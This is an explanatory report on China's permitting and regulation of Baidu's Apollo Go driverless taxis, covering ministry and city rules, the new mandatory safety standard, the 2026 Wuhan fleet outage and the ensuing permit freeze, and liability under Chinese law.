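# How China permits and regulates Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis

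## The authorities and national rules that apply to a robotaxi

Apollo Go, known in China as Luobo Kuaipao, is the driverless taxi service of Baidu, the Chinese search-engine and AI company. It is the country's largest such service. On its driverless trips nobody sits at the wheel, and staff in a remote centre monitor the cars. The fleet in a single city is large enough to block traffic. Some 80 to 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the main roads of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). China has no national statute on driverless cars yet, so individual cities issue the service's permits under ministry rules.

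Those rules depend on how much of the driving a car does by itself, which a national standard sorts into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3 (L3), the system drives under set conditions, but a person must take over on request. Apollo Go's cars are Level 4 (L4), which means the system also drives under set conditions but can bring the car to safety itself. Sun Hang, an engineer who helped draft China's new safety standard, told the Xinhua reporter 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that an L4 system does not rely on a driver in the car as its backstop.

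The "set conditions" are the design operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the system is built to drive. A car designed for city streets in light rain is outside these conditions in heavy snow. When an automated car cannot go on safely, it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which may mean pulling over or just stopping where it is. A stop that protects passengers on a side street can cause a rear-end collision on an elevated road. When the car is empty, safety depends mostly on this manoeuvre, because nobody on board can correct a bad one.

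### Who has to give permission

The current Road Traffic Safety Law assumes that a human drives. It requires anyone driving a motor vehicle to have a licence, and its rules of conduct apply to that person, so they apply to nobody when the driver's seat is empty. The national legislature published a draft revision in August 2026 with a separate chapter on automated cars, but until a revision passes, a driverless taxi needs special permission to be on the road.

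Four authorities regulate robotaxis. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, 工业和信息化部) decides whether a maker may produce and sell a given model, a step called vehicle admission. The police register cars, issue plates, enforce traffic rules and investigate crashes. The Ministry of Transport sets the terms for carrying passengers for hire. The city chooses which roads robotaxis may use and grants the trial permits.

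In practice, "the city" means the local arms of the same three ministries working together. In Shanghai, a 2026 consultation draft, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, puts the industry commission at the head of a joint working group, gives road transport and the opening of roads to the transport commission, and leaves plates and traffic safety to the police. The draft rules of the port city of Xiamen, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, divide the work similarly. The industry bureau checks each car's admission status against MIIT's announcements, the transport bureau handles commercial trial services, and the traffic police issue temporary plates. An operator must therefore follow each ministry's national rules and also deal with its local arm, which can grant or refuse a permit.

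Most of these rules rank low in the Chinese legal order. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose author warns that it is not authoritative, places many of the ministries' notices and trial measures in or near the class of administrative normative documents. Such documents must conform to higher law and generally may not create licences or penalties. This helps to explain why the ministries rely so heavily on "pilots" and "demonstrations", which they can organise without the power to change the traffic law.

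### The 2023 pilot

The most ambitious of these experiments began on 17 November 2023, when MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police), the housing ministry and the Ministry of Transport announced a programme to admit selected L3 and L4 models and let them onto roads in chosen cities. The models had to be ready for mass production. A carmaker had to apply in a consortium with an operator, as the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) explain in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*. The notice did not restrict who the operator might be, but the lawyers infer from the operator's duties that it must be fully able to run a fleet.

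The pilot's implementation guide, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, sets out those duties. The operator must be a legal entity registered in China with fixed premises in the city where the cars run. If it carries passengers or goods for hire, it also needs the ordinary transport licence for that business.

A car then passes through these steps:

1. The maker tests it in simulation, covering ordinary, dangerous and rare situations, and compares the results with track and road data to show that the simulation is credible.
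2. The car goes to a closed track, and only after passing there to public roads. The maker may not change the automated-driving software or hardware during the tests.
3. MIIT admits the model. Road use in the pilot cannot start before this.
4. The operator registers each car with the city's police. It must hold compulsory insurance and at least RMB 5 million of further accident liability cover per car.
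5. The car runs on roads that the city has designated, and technical means must prevent the automated system from switching on anywhere else.

The city's role is to designate the roads for the pilot. In 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于指定开放智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点路段的通告* (2024), for example, three Chongqing city departments named 17 stretches of road, ten on ordinary streets and seven on expressways, about 125 kilometres in all.

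Once the cars are running, the maker has to monitor their safety, file monthly and annual reports, and immediately report an analysis of any collision or near-collision linked to the automated system. It needs MIIT's approval before updating the automated-driving software. The operator watches the fleet in real time and employs monitors at a control platform and safety operators to watch over individual cars. Under the pilot, safety operators must sit in the driver's seat. They need at least three years' driving experience and no record of drink-driving, and must step in when the system calls for it or when conditions become unsuitable.

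After a crash, the maker and operator must upload video within two hours. The video must start at least 15 seconds before the event and end at least five seconds after it, though it can cover a shorter period if the system was switched on or off in that time. A written report is due within three working days. A party that does not hand over the required information bears responsibility for the accident.

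The guide's rules on traffic offences still centre on a human driver. Police deal with the safety operator under the existing rules, and turn to another party if they can establish that the automated system caused the offence.

City police may report a car to the city's responsible department once its system has caused three offences worth three or more penalty points each, or two crashes for which the car bears at least equal responsibility. They may also report a car after an incident with a large social impact or if they see a serious hazard. If the department's investigation confirms a safety hazard, the consortium must stop using that model and version of the system in all its cars. An operator must halt its cars if it fails to provide safety operators, withholds crash data, modifies cars without permission or does not connect them to the local monitoring platform. The ministries can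 suspend a participant for lapses in production quality or data security, or for other safety risks.

A hazard that cannot be eliminated leads to removal from the pilot. So do concealment, false documents, and any crash caused by the automated system that kills one person or seriously injures three, if the car bears the main responsibility. After removal, the maker must switch off the automated function.

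Under the pilot, two L3 models received conditional admission in 2025, according to MIIT's account in 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*, which mentions no L4 model. Apollo Go's cars are L4, so neither model can be one of them. The pilot would also suit Apollo Go badly, because having a safety operator in the driver's seat defeats the purpose of a driverless taxi.

Apollo Go therefore runs on city permits, which are based on trial rules that the ministries issued in 2021. The rules cover road tests and "demonstration applications", in which vehicles carry people or goods on a trial basis. Several cities have added a later stage in which the service may charge fares. The pilot leads to MIIT admission of the vehicle model and regular registration, but it keeps a person at the wheel. A city permit can allow an empty driver's seat, but it covers only a trial on designated roads in that city,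 and the operator must also satisfy officials in each new city.

### Carrying passengers for hire

The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in December 2023, cover buses, taxis, coaches and freight. A taxi operator needs the usual business licence, passenger liability insurance and a transport certificate for each car. Before starting operations, it must write a safety plan, have it professionally reviewed, and submit it with a risk assessment to the local transport, traffic police and emergency authorities.

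The guidelines require a "conditionally" or "highly" automated taxi to have one safety operator on board. Only a "fully" autonomous taxi may rely on remote safety operators, and then only in designated areas, with the city government's approval and at least one operator for every three cars. The guidelines take these terms from the national standard on automation levels, in which "highly automated" means Level 4 and "fully autonomous" means Level 5, a car with no limiting conditions. Taken literally, the permission to use remote operators, which is the best-known permission in the guidelines, does not extend to Apollo Go's cars because they are below Level 5.

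Cities have not applied the limit to their trials. Shanghai's final rules of October 2026 let L4 cars run tests and demonstrations with nobody on board, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. They require one remote operator per car by default, but the city may relax this to one for every three cars. The most likely explanation is that the ministry's guidelines apply to models that MIIT has already admitted, as their definition of an autonomous vehicle states, while demonstration permits fall under the separate trial regime of 2021. This is an inference from the two texts, and a strict official could dispute it because the guidelines invite local authorities to set tougher requirements but do not mention looser ones.

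On data the guidelines are more straightforward. The car must send key operating information in real time to the operator and the local authorities. If there is an accident or the automated function fails, the system must already have stored at least the preceding 90 seconds. The record has ten items:

- the vehicle's identity
- its control mode, which shows whether a person or the system was driving
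- its position
- its speed, acceleration and direction
- what the system perceived and how it responded
- the state of lights and signals
- all-round video of the outside
- video and audio from inside
- any remote commands the car received
- any malfunction

For a driverless taxi, the remote commands may be the most useful item, because without them an investigator could not tell a software mistake from one made in the control centre. A separate mandatory standard on recording automated-driving data, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026.

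### The mandatory safety standard

Until 2026, the national technical requirements for automated-driving systems were only recommended. On 30 July 2026, the standards authorities approved GB 44721-2026, the first mandatory Chinese safety standard for L3 and L4 systems. It is due to take effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking.

Its central requirement is that the system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The system must also not create unreasonable risk for its users or anyone else on the road. MIIT's account in 法治网 gives no crash rate for this benchmark, so much depends on how a maker proves that its system meets it.

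The proof has three parts. Inspectors first examine the company, which must run a safety management system covering policy, risk management, assurance and improvement, and keep running it after the cars are in use. They then examine the safety case, the file in which the maker argues that its system is safe. According to 刘 (2026), in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批*, the draft that MIIT sent for approval in June 2026 requires an argument and test evidence for each claim in this file, and mileage alone would not be enough. Finally, an independent laboratory tests the real system on a track, on the road and in simulation. Sun told 唐 that the test scenarios include electric bicycles.

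The minimal-risk rules are stricter for L4 than for L3. By Sun's account, an L3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic, while an L4 car should aim to reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. In 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), the industry researcher Ji Xuehong says the standard requires cars to pull over and not to stop in the middle of the road. Sun describes this only as an aim, which is a weaker requirement. The difference matters a great deal because a car whose steering has failed may be unable to reach the kerb, and its compliance would depend on how much leeway the standard allows.

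Loss of communication is the harder case. 凤凰网科技 attributes Apollo Go's recent Wuhan stoppage to a broken link between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the minimal-risk manoeuvre and left the cars standing where they were. The same article reports that the June approval draft requires the on-board system to work out a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. According to 刘, that draft also says an L4 system must not depend on remote assistance to drive, and that it keeps the whole driving task even while a remote assistant is helping. The law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) interprets an earlier draft as allowing remote help in situations the system could not handle, such as collisions and malfunctions, and requiring monitoring of the communications.

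It is less certain how much of this survived in the final text, which became public on 31 August 2026. 新浪汽车's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026) confirms that the L4 requirements still include a part on remote assistance, but it does not give the wording, and MIIT's account does not mention communication failure. The requirement that the vehicle handle a lost connection by itself probably remains in some form, since a system that needed a network connection to reach safety would hardly fit the definition of L4. But the only published description of the specific rule comes from the draft, and it would be a mistake to cite the draft's wording as law.

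The standard is mandatory, but it has limited immediate force for cars already on the road under city permits. MIIT will enforce it through product approval, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies. Under the approval draft, new models would have to comply from 1 July 2027, and models with existing approval would have until 1 August 2028 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). These dates apply to models that go through MIIT, so they give cities no rule for trial fleets whose automated systems never went through that approval. MIIT's account does not mention such fleets.

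The standard can still apply to Apollo Go in other ways. Chinese law forbids the production or sale of goods that fail an applicable mandatory standard, which will affect any new car that Baidu orders after July 2027. A city can also make compliance a condition of its permits, and would have good reason to after what happened in Wuhan. Shanghai already requires cars in full commercial service, but not those in demonstrations, to be listed in MIIT's catalogue of admitted vehicles. From July 2027, a new model will have to meet GB 44721-2026 for MIIT to admit it.

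## Getting permission in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities

An operator gets a series of permits in each Chinese city, each allowing a little more than the last. The ministries' 2021 trial rules, which took effect on 1 September that year according to SESEC, are still the foundation. Chongqing's motorway-testing rules of May 2026, for example, cite them as a legal basis.

### The stages

Before a company may apply to use public roads, an accredited outside laboratory must test its automated-driving system on a closed track. The ministries' consultation draft of the 2021 rules lists eight test items for every car, including responses to traffic lights, pedestrians and surrounding vehicles, emergency avoidance, and handing control to a person. The laboratory adds any other tests that the car's design operating conditions require.

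The road test comes next. The applicant must be a legal entity registered in China (a foreign maker may apply through its Chinese distributor). Under the draft, it also needs relevant experience in making, developing or testing vehicles, enough money to pay damages, and the ability to monitor its cars live and reconstruct what happened in an incident. Its application has to include:

- the laboratory's report and the company's own simulation and track results
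- a statement of the automation level and the design operating conditions, matched against the traffic on the roads it wants to use
- a test plan that outside reviewers have approved
- proof of at least RMB 5 million of accident cover per car

If the city agrees, it issues a notice naming the cars, the test drivers and the roads, normally for no more than 18 months. The police then issue temporary plates. Only trained test staff may ride. Before changing software or hardware in a way that could affect the car's performance, a company must stop testing and go back to the authorities.

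Before a demonstration application, the draft requires at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the same roads, with no traffic offence and no accident for which the car's side was responsible. Shenzhen's checklist for applicants requires the same amount from each car, so the final rules seem to have kept the threshold. The threshold is low, since a busy taxi covers 1,000 kilometres in a few days. The draft also bars the operator from commercial transport at this stage, though it may carry passengers to try out a business model.

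Fares therefore need the later stage that some cities have added. Both Beijing's draft regulation of June 2024 and 厦门市工信局 call it demonstration operation.

To remove the safety operator from its cars, a company must go through the permit stages again and get separate local permission at each one, because the national draft assumes a driver who can act "from inside the car". The Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) requires the company to complete road tests with a driver first. The company must reach a "prescribed" mileage or time without offences or accidents caused by the car, and keep human interventions below a "prescribed" rate. The rules leave these figures to be set elsewhere.

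### Using one city's results in another

A company that has tested in one city can reuse some of that work when it applies to another. Under the national draft, it submits its original application, the first city's notice and evidence that its testing there was safe. It also submits a new test plan and a comparison of the car's design operating conditions with the new city's roads. The second city can require extra tests for local conditions, but it cannot repeat general tests that the car has already passed under national or industry standards.

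A company can use its test results from one city in another, but it usually needs a new permit there. The draft allows, but does not require, a city to accept another city's notice and plates outright. Similarly, under Beijing's current law, the industry department "may" simplify its checks for a company with experience elsewhere, but does not have to.

### Beijing

Beijing's requirements were demanding from early on. The city's 2019 trial rules required a first batch of up to five identical cars to drive a combined 5,000 kilometres on a closed site, with each car driving at least 100 kilometres and one driving at least 1,000. An agency acting for the city then checked the documents and inspected the cars, a panel of experts that met monthly assessed them, and the transport, police and industry departments decided at a joint meeting. Under the deadlines in the rules, an application with no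 problems would take about two months.

Carrying passengers required far more driving than the national rules later did:

| Passenger stage | Automated road mileage in the stage before | Cars allowed | Who could ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 km | 5 to 50 | The company's own staff |
| 2 | 500,000 km | 20 to 100 | Volunteers from the public |
| 3 | 1 million km | 50 to 200 | Volunteers from the public |

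These totals cover all the company's cars combined, so they can't be compared directly with Shenzhen's 1,000 kilometres per car. A test driver stayed at the wheel in all three stages. In the third, if the volunteers agreed in writing, the company could leave out the engineer who otherwise rode along.

The next steps came in a demonstration zone that Beijing began setting up in September 2020, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Passes Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2025). Its centre is Yizhuang, a southern suburb that contains the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area. The zone let officials try a policy in one district before extending it to the rest of the capital. In October 2021 the zone issued its first notices for driverless road tests to Baidu and its rival Pony.ai, covering more than 100 kilometres of road in a 20-square-kilometre area, China Daily's *BDA launches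 self-driving vehicle testing* (2021) reported. By the start of 2025 it had licensed 33 companies and nearly 900 vehicles, which had driven over 32 million kilometres in tests, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens support for autonomous driving technology as Beijing passes new regulations* (2025).

The city's legislature then put the system on a firmer footing with the *Beijing Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (北京市自动驾驶汽车条例), which it passed on 31 December 2024 and which took effect on 1 April 2025. It covers cars from L3 upwards throughout the municipality. Its main addition is a "road-use pilot" (道路应用试点) after the two national stages, in place of the separate demonstration-operation stage in the 2024 draft. A robotaxi company gets there as follows:

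1. It applies to the city's industry department for a road test. The department reviews the application and assigns roads, and the police issue temporary plates.
2. Once it has met the conditions, it applies in the same way for a demonstration application.
3. It asks the industry department for a safety assessment, which may involve an expert panel and an accredited laboratory. Cars that pass can get automated-vehicle plates.
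4. It applies to the transport department for a pilot qualification. It has to show that it can run the service and bear liability, that its staff are qualified, and that it has a plan covering the area, routes, number of cars and emergency measures.

The regulation contains no mileage thresholds. It leaves those, along with the assessment method and the length of a pilot, to the departments.

Taxis are among the permitted uses. The transport department opens uses to automated cars in stages and by area. It and the other departments set the total number of vehicles for each use, so even a fully qualified operator cannot decide alone how far to expand. Once its cars are in service, the operator must mark them clearly, report operating information to the transport department and have an outside body inspect the cars regularly.

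The regulation requires a pilot to have safety operators and platform monitors "as prescribed" to watch the cars, give warnings and take control when needed. The 2024 draft referred to a "(remote) safety operator", but the final text drops "(remote)" and adds the platform monitors. It neither forbids running a car without a safety operator on board nor plainly authorises it, so a company has to look to the departments' detailed rules for that permission.

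Companies must upload vehicle operating data to a city platform and may collect only data related to driving and traffic safety. Passengers can consult data on an accident or fault during their own ride. Companies must also have an emergency response plan, hold regular drills, and act and report at once when an emergency happens or seems imminent. If a car breaks down or leaves its permitted area, the driver or safety operator should take measures such as assuming control, switching on the hazard lights or moving it out of the way. This works well enough with somebody on board, but a remote operator depends on the connection to the car, which failed in the Wuhan outage.

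The draft also expressly allowed the departments to suspend tests and demonstrations, but the final regulation gives them no such general power. Officials can end a road-use pilot if the operator neglects maintenance and inspection, with serious consequences. Otherwise the penalties are small for a company of Baidu's size: RMB 10,000 to 30,000 for refusing to correct failures in maintenance or staffing, and RMB 30,000 to 100,000 plus confiscated earnings for running a pilot without permission. To halt a fleet for a few weeks, a department needs another legal basis, such as the national rules or the terms of the permit.

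### Wuhan

Wuhan was one of the cities already trying out demonstration applications when the ministries wrote the 2021 rules, according to their explanatory note to the draft. Hubei's provincial legislature approved the city's own legislation, the Wuhan Regulation on Promoting the Development of Intelligent Connected Vehicles (武汉市智能网联汽车发展促进条例), at the end of 2024, as Zhai (2025) reported in *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?* The regulation took effect on 1 March 2025. "Intelligent connected vehicle" is an official Chinese term that includes automated cars.

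Wuhan's regulations are partly industrial policy. They include measures to support technological innovation, build infrastructure and promote the use of intelligent connected vehicles, according to Amara's *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in Yicai Global's *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules*, says the Beijing and Wuhan regulations concentrate on getting automated cars into use, while the earlier ones in Shenzhen and Shanghai deal mainly with testing.

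Apollo Go had already done most of its expansion in Wuhan under trial rules, so the regulation cannot explain that growth. In October 2024 the service had more than 400 driverless cars there, covering over 3,000 square kilometres, according to Xinhua's *China's burgeoning autonomous driving industry fuels robotaxi use, development* (2025). That area is more than a third of the municipality.

The law was little obstacle to Wuhan opening such a large area. The national draft lets local authorities choose "typical" roads and areas that can support automated driving, and it sets no maximum. Infrastructure also helped, because Wuhan has a national test zone in its Economic and Technological Development Zone, with what China Daily's *WEDZ pioneers smart vehicles, intelligent infrastructure* (2025) calls the country's largest 5G-enabled area for communication between vehicles and roads. But 3,000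 square kilometres reaches far beyond one development zone, so the roadside equipment explains where the trials began better than how far they spread. They probably spread that far for political reasons, because Wuhan is a carmaking city, home to the state-owned manufacturer Dongfeng, and its government wanted the industry.

### Apollo Go's path in the two cities

Baidu had permission for driverless tests in Beijing by October 2021, but its first paid rides with only passengers in the car began in Wuhan in August 2022, with five cars running only in the daytime. Baidu began driverless demonstration rides in Beijing in March 2023, initially with ten cars.

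| Date | City | What Apollo Go could do | Cars | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Beijing | Driverless road tests | Unclear | 20 km², with over 100 km of roads |
| August 2022 | Wuhan | Paid rides with nobody else on board | 5 | 13 km² |
| March 2023 | Beijing | Demonstration rides with nobody else on board | 10 | Part of Yizhuang |
| October 2024 | Wuhan | Driverless service to the public | Over 400 | Over 3,000 km² |

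It is unclear how much mileage Baidu had to show for each of these steps. The national minimum of 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres applies to the move from road test to demonstration application, and Beijing's much higher 2019 figures applied to passenger tests with a driver, so neither requirement may apply to an empty car.

In a little over two years, the Wuhan fleet grew about eightyfold and the area it served grew more than two hundredfold. Beijing had a more elaborate procedure and reached driverless passenger rides seven months after Wuhan. The delay probably had more to do with how much risk each city would accept than with the number of stages in its procedure, since both cities followed the same national rules and dealt with the same company.

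### Shenzhen

Shenzhen went further than either city in one respect, by creating its own way for automated cars to reach the market. Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2024), the official English text of a law the city adopted in June 2022, allows a model to be sold and registered if it is listed in either the national catalogue or Shenzhen's own. To get a model into the local catalogue, a maker has to meet the city's technical standards and pass an inspection. Each car then has to be registered with the police, and a commercial operator also needs the transport department's consent.

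Under the regulation, much as in the Ministry of Transport's guidelines, a registered car may run without a driver only if it is "fully" automated, and then only on roads that the police designate. An L4 robotaxi without a driver therefore has to operate under the testing and demonstration rules. The regulation helps with this by letting the city open whole districts to trials and explore commercial pilots in them.

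Shenzhen has since made those trials easier to enter. A company used to lose its eligibility for the next stage if its car bore responsibility for any accident during testing. According to SMM's *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing*, only accidents for which the car's side has primary or higher responsibility now count. Chinese police assign degrees of blame for a crash, so a car equally at fault with another driver would no longer disqualify the company. The condition on traffic offences has not changed. The concession is considerable but defensible, because a large test fleet in dense traffic will have some shared-fault scrapes, and a single one is little evidence of how well the system drives.

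Districts have also issued their own rules. In April 2026, Pingshan, in eastern Shenzhen, adopted measures for tests, demonstrations and paid pilots with nobody in the driver's seat, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Its detailed rules from May set thresholds that rise with each stage.

### Is it sensible to license city by city?

The best argument for local permits is that they let regulators learn before they legislate. Guangzhou and Changsha had already allowed tests with an empty driver's seat when the ministries came to revise their 2018 testing rules, and the ministries surveyed local experience before starting the revision. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2024) argues that national legislation is premature and that local pilots can supply the experience it will need. Baidu supported some of the research, according to the article's funding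 note. Cities can also write rules that suit their own roads. Chongqing, which is built on steep hills, passed a law in September 2026 that provides for testing on mountain roads.

The burden of separate city rules falls first on operators. More than 50 cities have issued rules, by Yicai Global's count. Before the 2021 rules, European suppliers had complained that safety-test standards were not uniform, according to the European Chamber's *Close Door Auto Components Working Group Meeting on ICV regulation in Chinese*. The ban on repeating general tests addressed part of this complaint, but a company still needs a new application, test plan and plates in each city, and must then meet different staffing rules. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, normally requires at least one remote safety operator for every three cars, while Shanghai initially requires one for each car.

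City limits are also poor boundaries for a taxi service. Hope (2025) reported in *Beijing Introduces New Rules as China Pushes Self-Driving Tech* that four districts in southern China had to sign an agreement to let robotaxis travel between cities. Even within Shenzhen, a draft revision of the testing rules promises to support districts in recognising each other's results, which suggests that they did not always do so already.

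On balance, local permits made sense when nobody knew what to require of a driverless car, but they make less sense now as a way to examine the technology. A software fault in Wuhan is likely to exist in every other city that runs the same version, and another local review of the same laboratory report will not find it. But cities know better than national ministries which roads can take robotaxis, how many they can take, and how quickly someone can reach a stranded one. A national technical examination, with cities still controlling roads and fleet size, would keep most of the benefit of local permits, and the mandatory safety standard is a partial step toward this.

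Neither level has yet dealt well with the risks of large fleets. A car or group of cars meets the mileage thresholds by driving without offences or serious blame for accidents. A fleet can meet them all and still depend on a single cloud platform, whose failure stops a hundred cars at once. To detect this weakness before a fleet expands, a city would have to require the operator to disconnect many cars at once and show where they end up.

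## When the service fails: suspension, return and liability

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, callers began telling Wuhan's traffic police hotline that Apollo Go cars were stuck in the middle of the road. 凤凰网科技 reported that the second and third ring roads were among those affected and that several vehicles ran into the stopped cars from behind. It put the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100, while other Chinese media counted more than 100. The police said that the probable cause was a system fault, that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt.

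Some passengers got out much faster than others. One told reporters that the car turned a corner and stopped, according to 消费日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A message on the screen said staff would arrive within about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent who spoke of a network fault, opened the door and walked away. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system ended each call. The company's helpline answered only after more than 20 attempts, and the rescue staff were still slow to come, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived. 王's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026) reports that one passenger who was stranded on an elevated road and too frightened to get out later received a half-price coupon.

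If the door is unlocked, a passenger in a stopped car can get out on a side street, but on an elevated road they need someone to come for them. Baidu probably planned its helpline and rescue crews for only a few cars failing at a time. When a hundred stopped at once, both were overloaded, and passengers had no other way to get help.

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation was under way and the authorities would publish its findings. They had not done so by early September, when 消费日报 noted that Baidu had not explained the cause either.

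The usual explanation, a lost link to Baidu's cloud platform, is still unofficial. 凤凰网科技 gave it in July, but in August reported a fault in the cloud system itself. The agent gave a third explanation, a network fault. All three suggest that the fault was not in the individual cars, but they would require different repairs. A second network connection would help if the link failed, but not if the servers behind it failed.

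### The permit freeze and the return

In April, China stopped issuing new permits for L4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The sources said three agencies, including MIIT, had met earlier that month with officials from cities with robotaxis or pilots. The agencies told local governments to fully review their programmes and monitor safety more closely. During the freeze, companies could not add cars to a fleet, start a test project or enter a new city. Existing services could continue, and Pony.ai said its cars were running normally in four cities.

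Bloomberg cited no official notice, and MIIT, the police ministry and the transport ministry did not answer its questions. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) gives the review some independent support, citing the business magazine Caixin for an industry-wide self-inspection after the outage. The evidence for the freeze itself comes from Bloomberg's sources. If those sources are right, the ministries got city officials to halt permits that the ministries do not issue themselves. This is quick, but a company cannot tell what it must do to end an unpublished freeze, and cannot easily challenge it.

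Regulators had earlier stopped approvals for several months in late 2024, to calm Wuhan residents who had protested that year that Apollo Go would cost taxi drivers their jobs, Bloomberg reported. Permits resumed in early 2025. That freeze was about jobs, so a company's safety record does not fully protect it from a halt.

The review after the Wuhan outage ended in late June 2026, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, another Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of automated driving, for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go had also stopped operating in several other cities. By 26 June, its service was back to normal in Shenzhen, Suzhou, Chongqing and Chengdu, but it still offered no rides in Nanjing or Hefei, according to 王.

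Accounts of Apollo Go's return to Wuhan conflict. From early July, residents posted pictures of its cars on the road, some with a safety driver inside, while most of the fleet sat under covers in car parks. On 3 August 凤凰网科技 reported that people could book rides in three districts: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. 消费日报 reported that users in the development zone completed trips, but that in Caidian the app accepted orders and then found no car for a long time. On 27 November 虎嗅网 reported second-hand that local authorities had told a resident that month that Apollo Go was road-testing in the development zone to prepare for resuming its commercial pilot in batches.

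Road tests are closed to the public, so the November reply cannot describe the public service people reported in August. Apollo Go may have run a limited service and then withdrawn it, or the authorities may have meant only the areas that had not reopened. The second reading is a little more likely, since 虎嗅网 also writes that some areas had gradually resumed. Either way, Apollo Go had not fully restored its Wuhan service almost eight months after the outage. Wuhan had been its largest driverless operation in China, so the lost business probably cost Baidu far more than any fine under the city regulations would have.

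### Who answers for harm today

The outage injured nobody, so it did not show what happens when a driverless car hurts someone. Chinese law treats the traffic offence, the victim's compensation, the maker's liability for a defective product and any crime as separate matters.

Traffic offences are the most awkward of these under the present law, because its rules of conduct apply to a driver. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation addresses this. According to the official explanation quoted in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* (沈, 2024), if the car has a driver, the driver is responsible for offences and accidents, and if it does not, the owner and manager are in principle responsible. The manager is whoever lawfully controls the car without owning it, such as a company that leases it.

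Shenzhen could do this because it is a special economic zone with wider legislative powers. The explanation refers to "fully" automated (Level 5) cars, but Shen reads the rule as also covering Level 4. A court would probably agree, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a driverless Level 4 car. Shenzhen amended the regulation in 2026, so the wording may have changed.

Beijing and Wuhan lack the power that special zones have to depart from national law. Their regulations can impose duties on operators, but an injured person's claim there still starts from the national rules.

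Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law contains the main rule on compensation. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to a fixed limit, and the rest depends on who was involved:

- If two motor vehicles collide, each side pays according to its fault.
- If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist who was not at fault, the vehicle's side pays everything.
- If the pedestrian or cyclist was partly at fault, the vehicle's side pays less.
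- If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10 per cent.
- If the pedestrian or cyclist caused the collision deliberately, it pays nothing.

The police assign each party a degree of responsibility in a written determination. According to 沈, a party with full responsibility normally pays 100 per cent of the loss, main responsibility 70 per cent, equal responsibility 50 per cent and secondary responsibility 30 per cent. Judges usually follow the police determination but may depart from it. In one Guangxi case, the police held a motorcyclist and a pedestrian equally responsible, but the court assigned the motorcyclist main responsibility because motor vehicles are more dangerous.

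The rear-end collisions in Wuhan would fall under the rule for two motor vehicles. A driver who hits a stationary car has normally been following too closely or not looking. But a human driver who breaks down must switch on the hazard lights, move the car if possible and put out a warning sign. An empty car cannot put out a sign, so the police could reasonably divide the blame.

Article 76 does not specify who "the vehicle's side" is when nobody is driving. Chinese scholars generally look for whoever controls the vehicle's operation and benefits from it, 沈 writes. Apollo Go's operator is the obvious candidate under that test, because it directs the fleet and collects the fares. Fault is harder to establish, because Chinese courts understand it as intention or carelessness, and software has neither. A court applying article 76 still needs a finding of fault to choose between full payment and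 10 per cent. The practical answer is for courts to judge what the car did against the traffic rules, as the police already do with human drivers, but no national provision requires them to.

An injured passenger has a simpler claim, because article 823 of the Civil Code makes a carrier liable for injury during the journey unless it results from the passenger's health or the passenger caused it deliberately or through gross negligence. 消费日报 reported that Apollo Go's terms have, since 18 August, included a statement that the technology is still being tested and that users voluntarily accept risks such as network failure, hacking and loss of power. These terms will not defeat an injury claim, because article 506 of the Code invalidates contract clauses that exclude liability for personal injury. They may have more effect on claims for delay, such as those of the passengers stuck in Wuhan.

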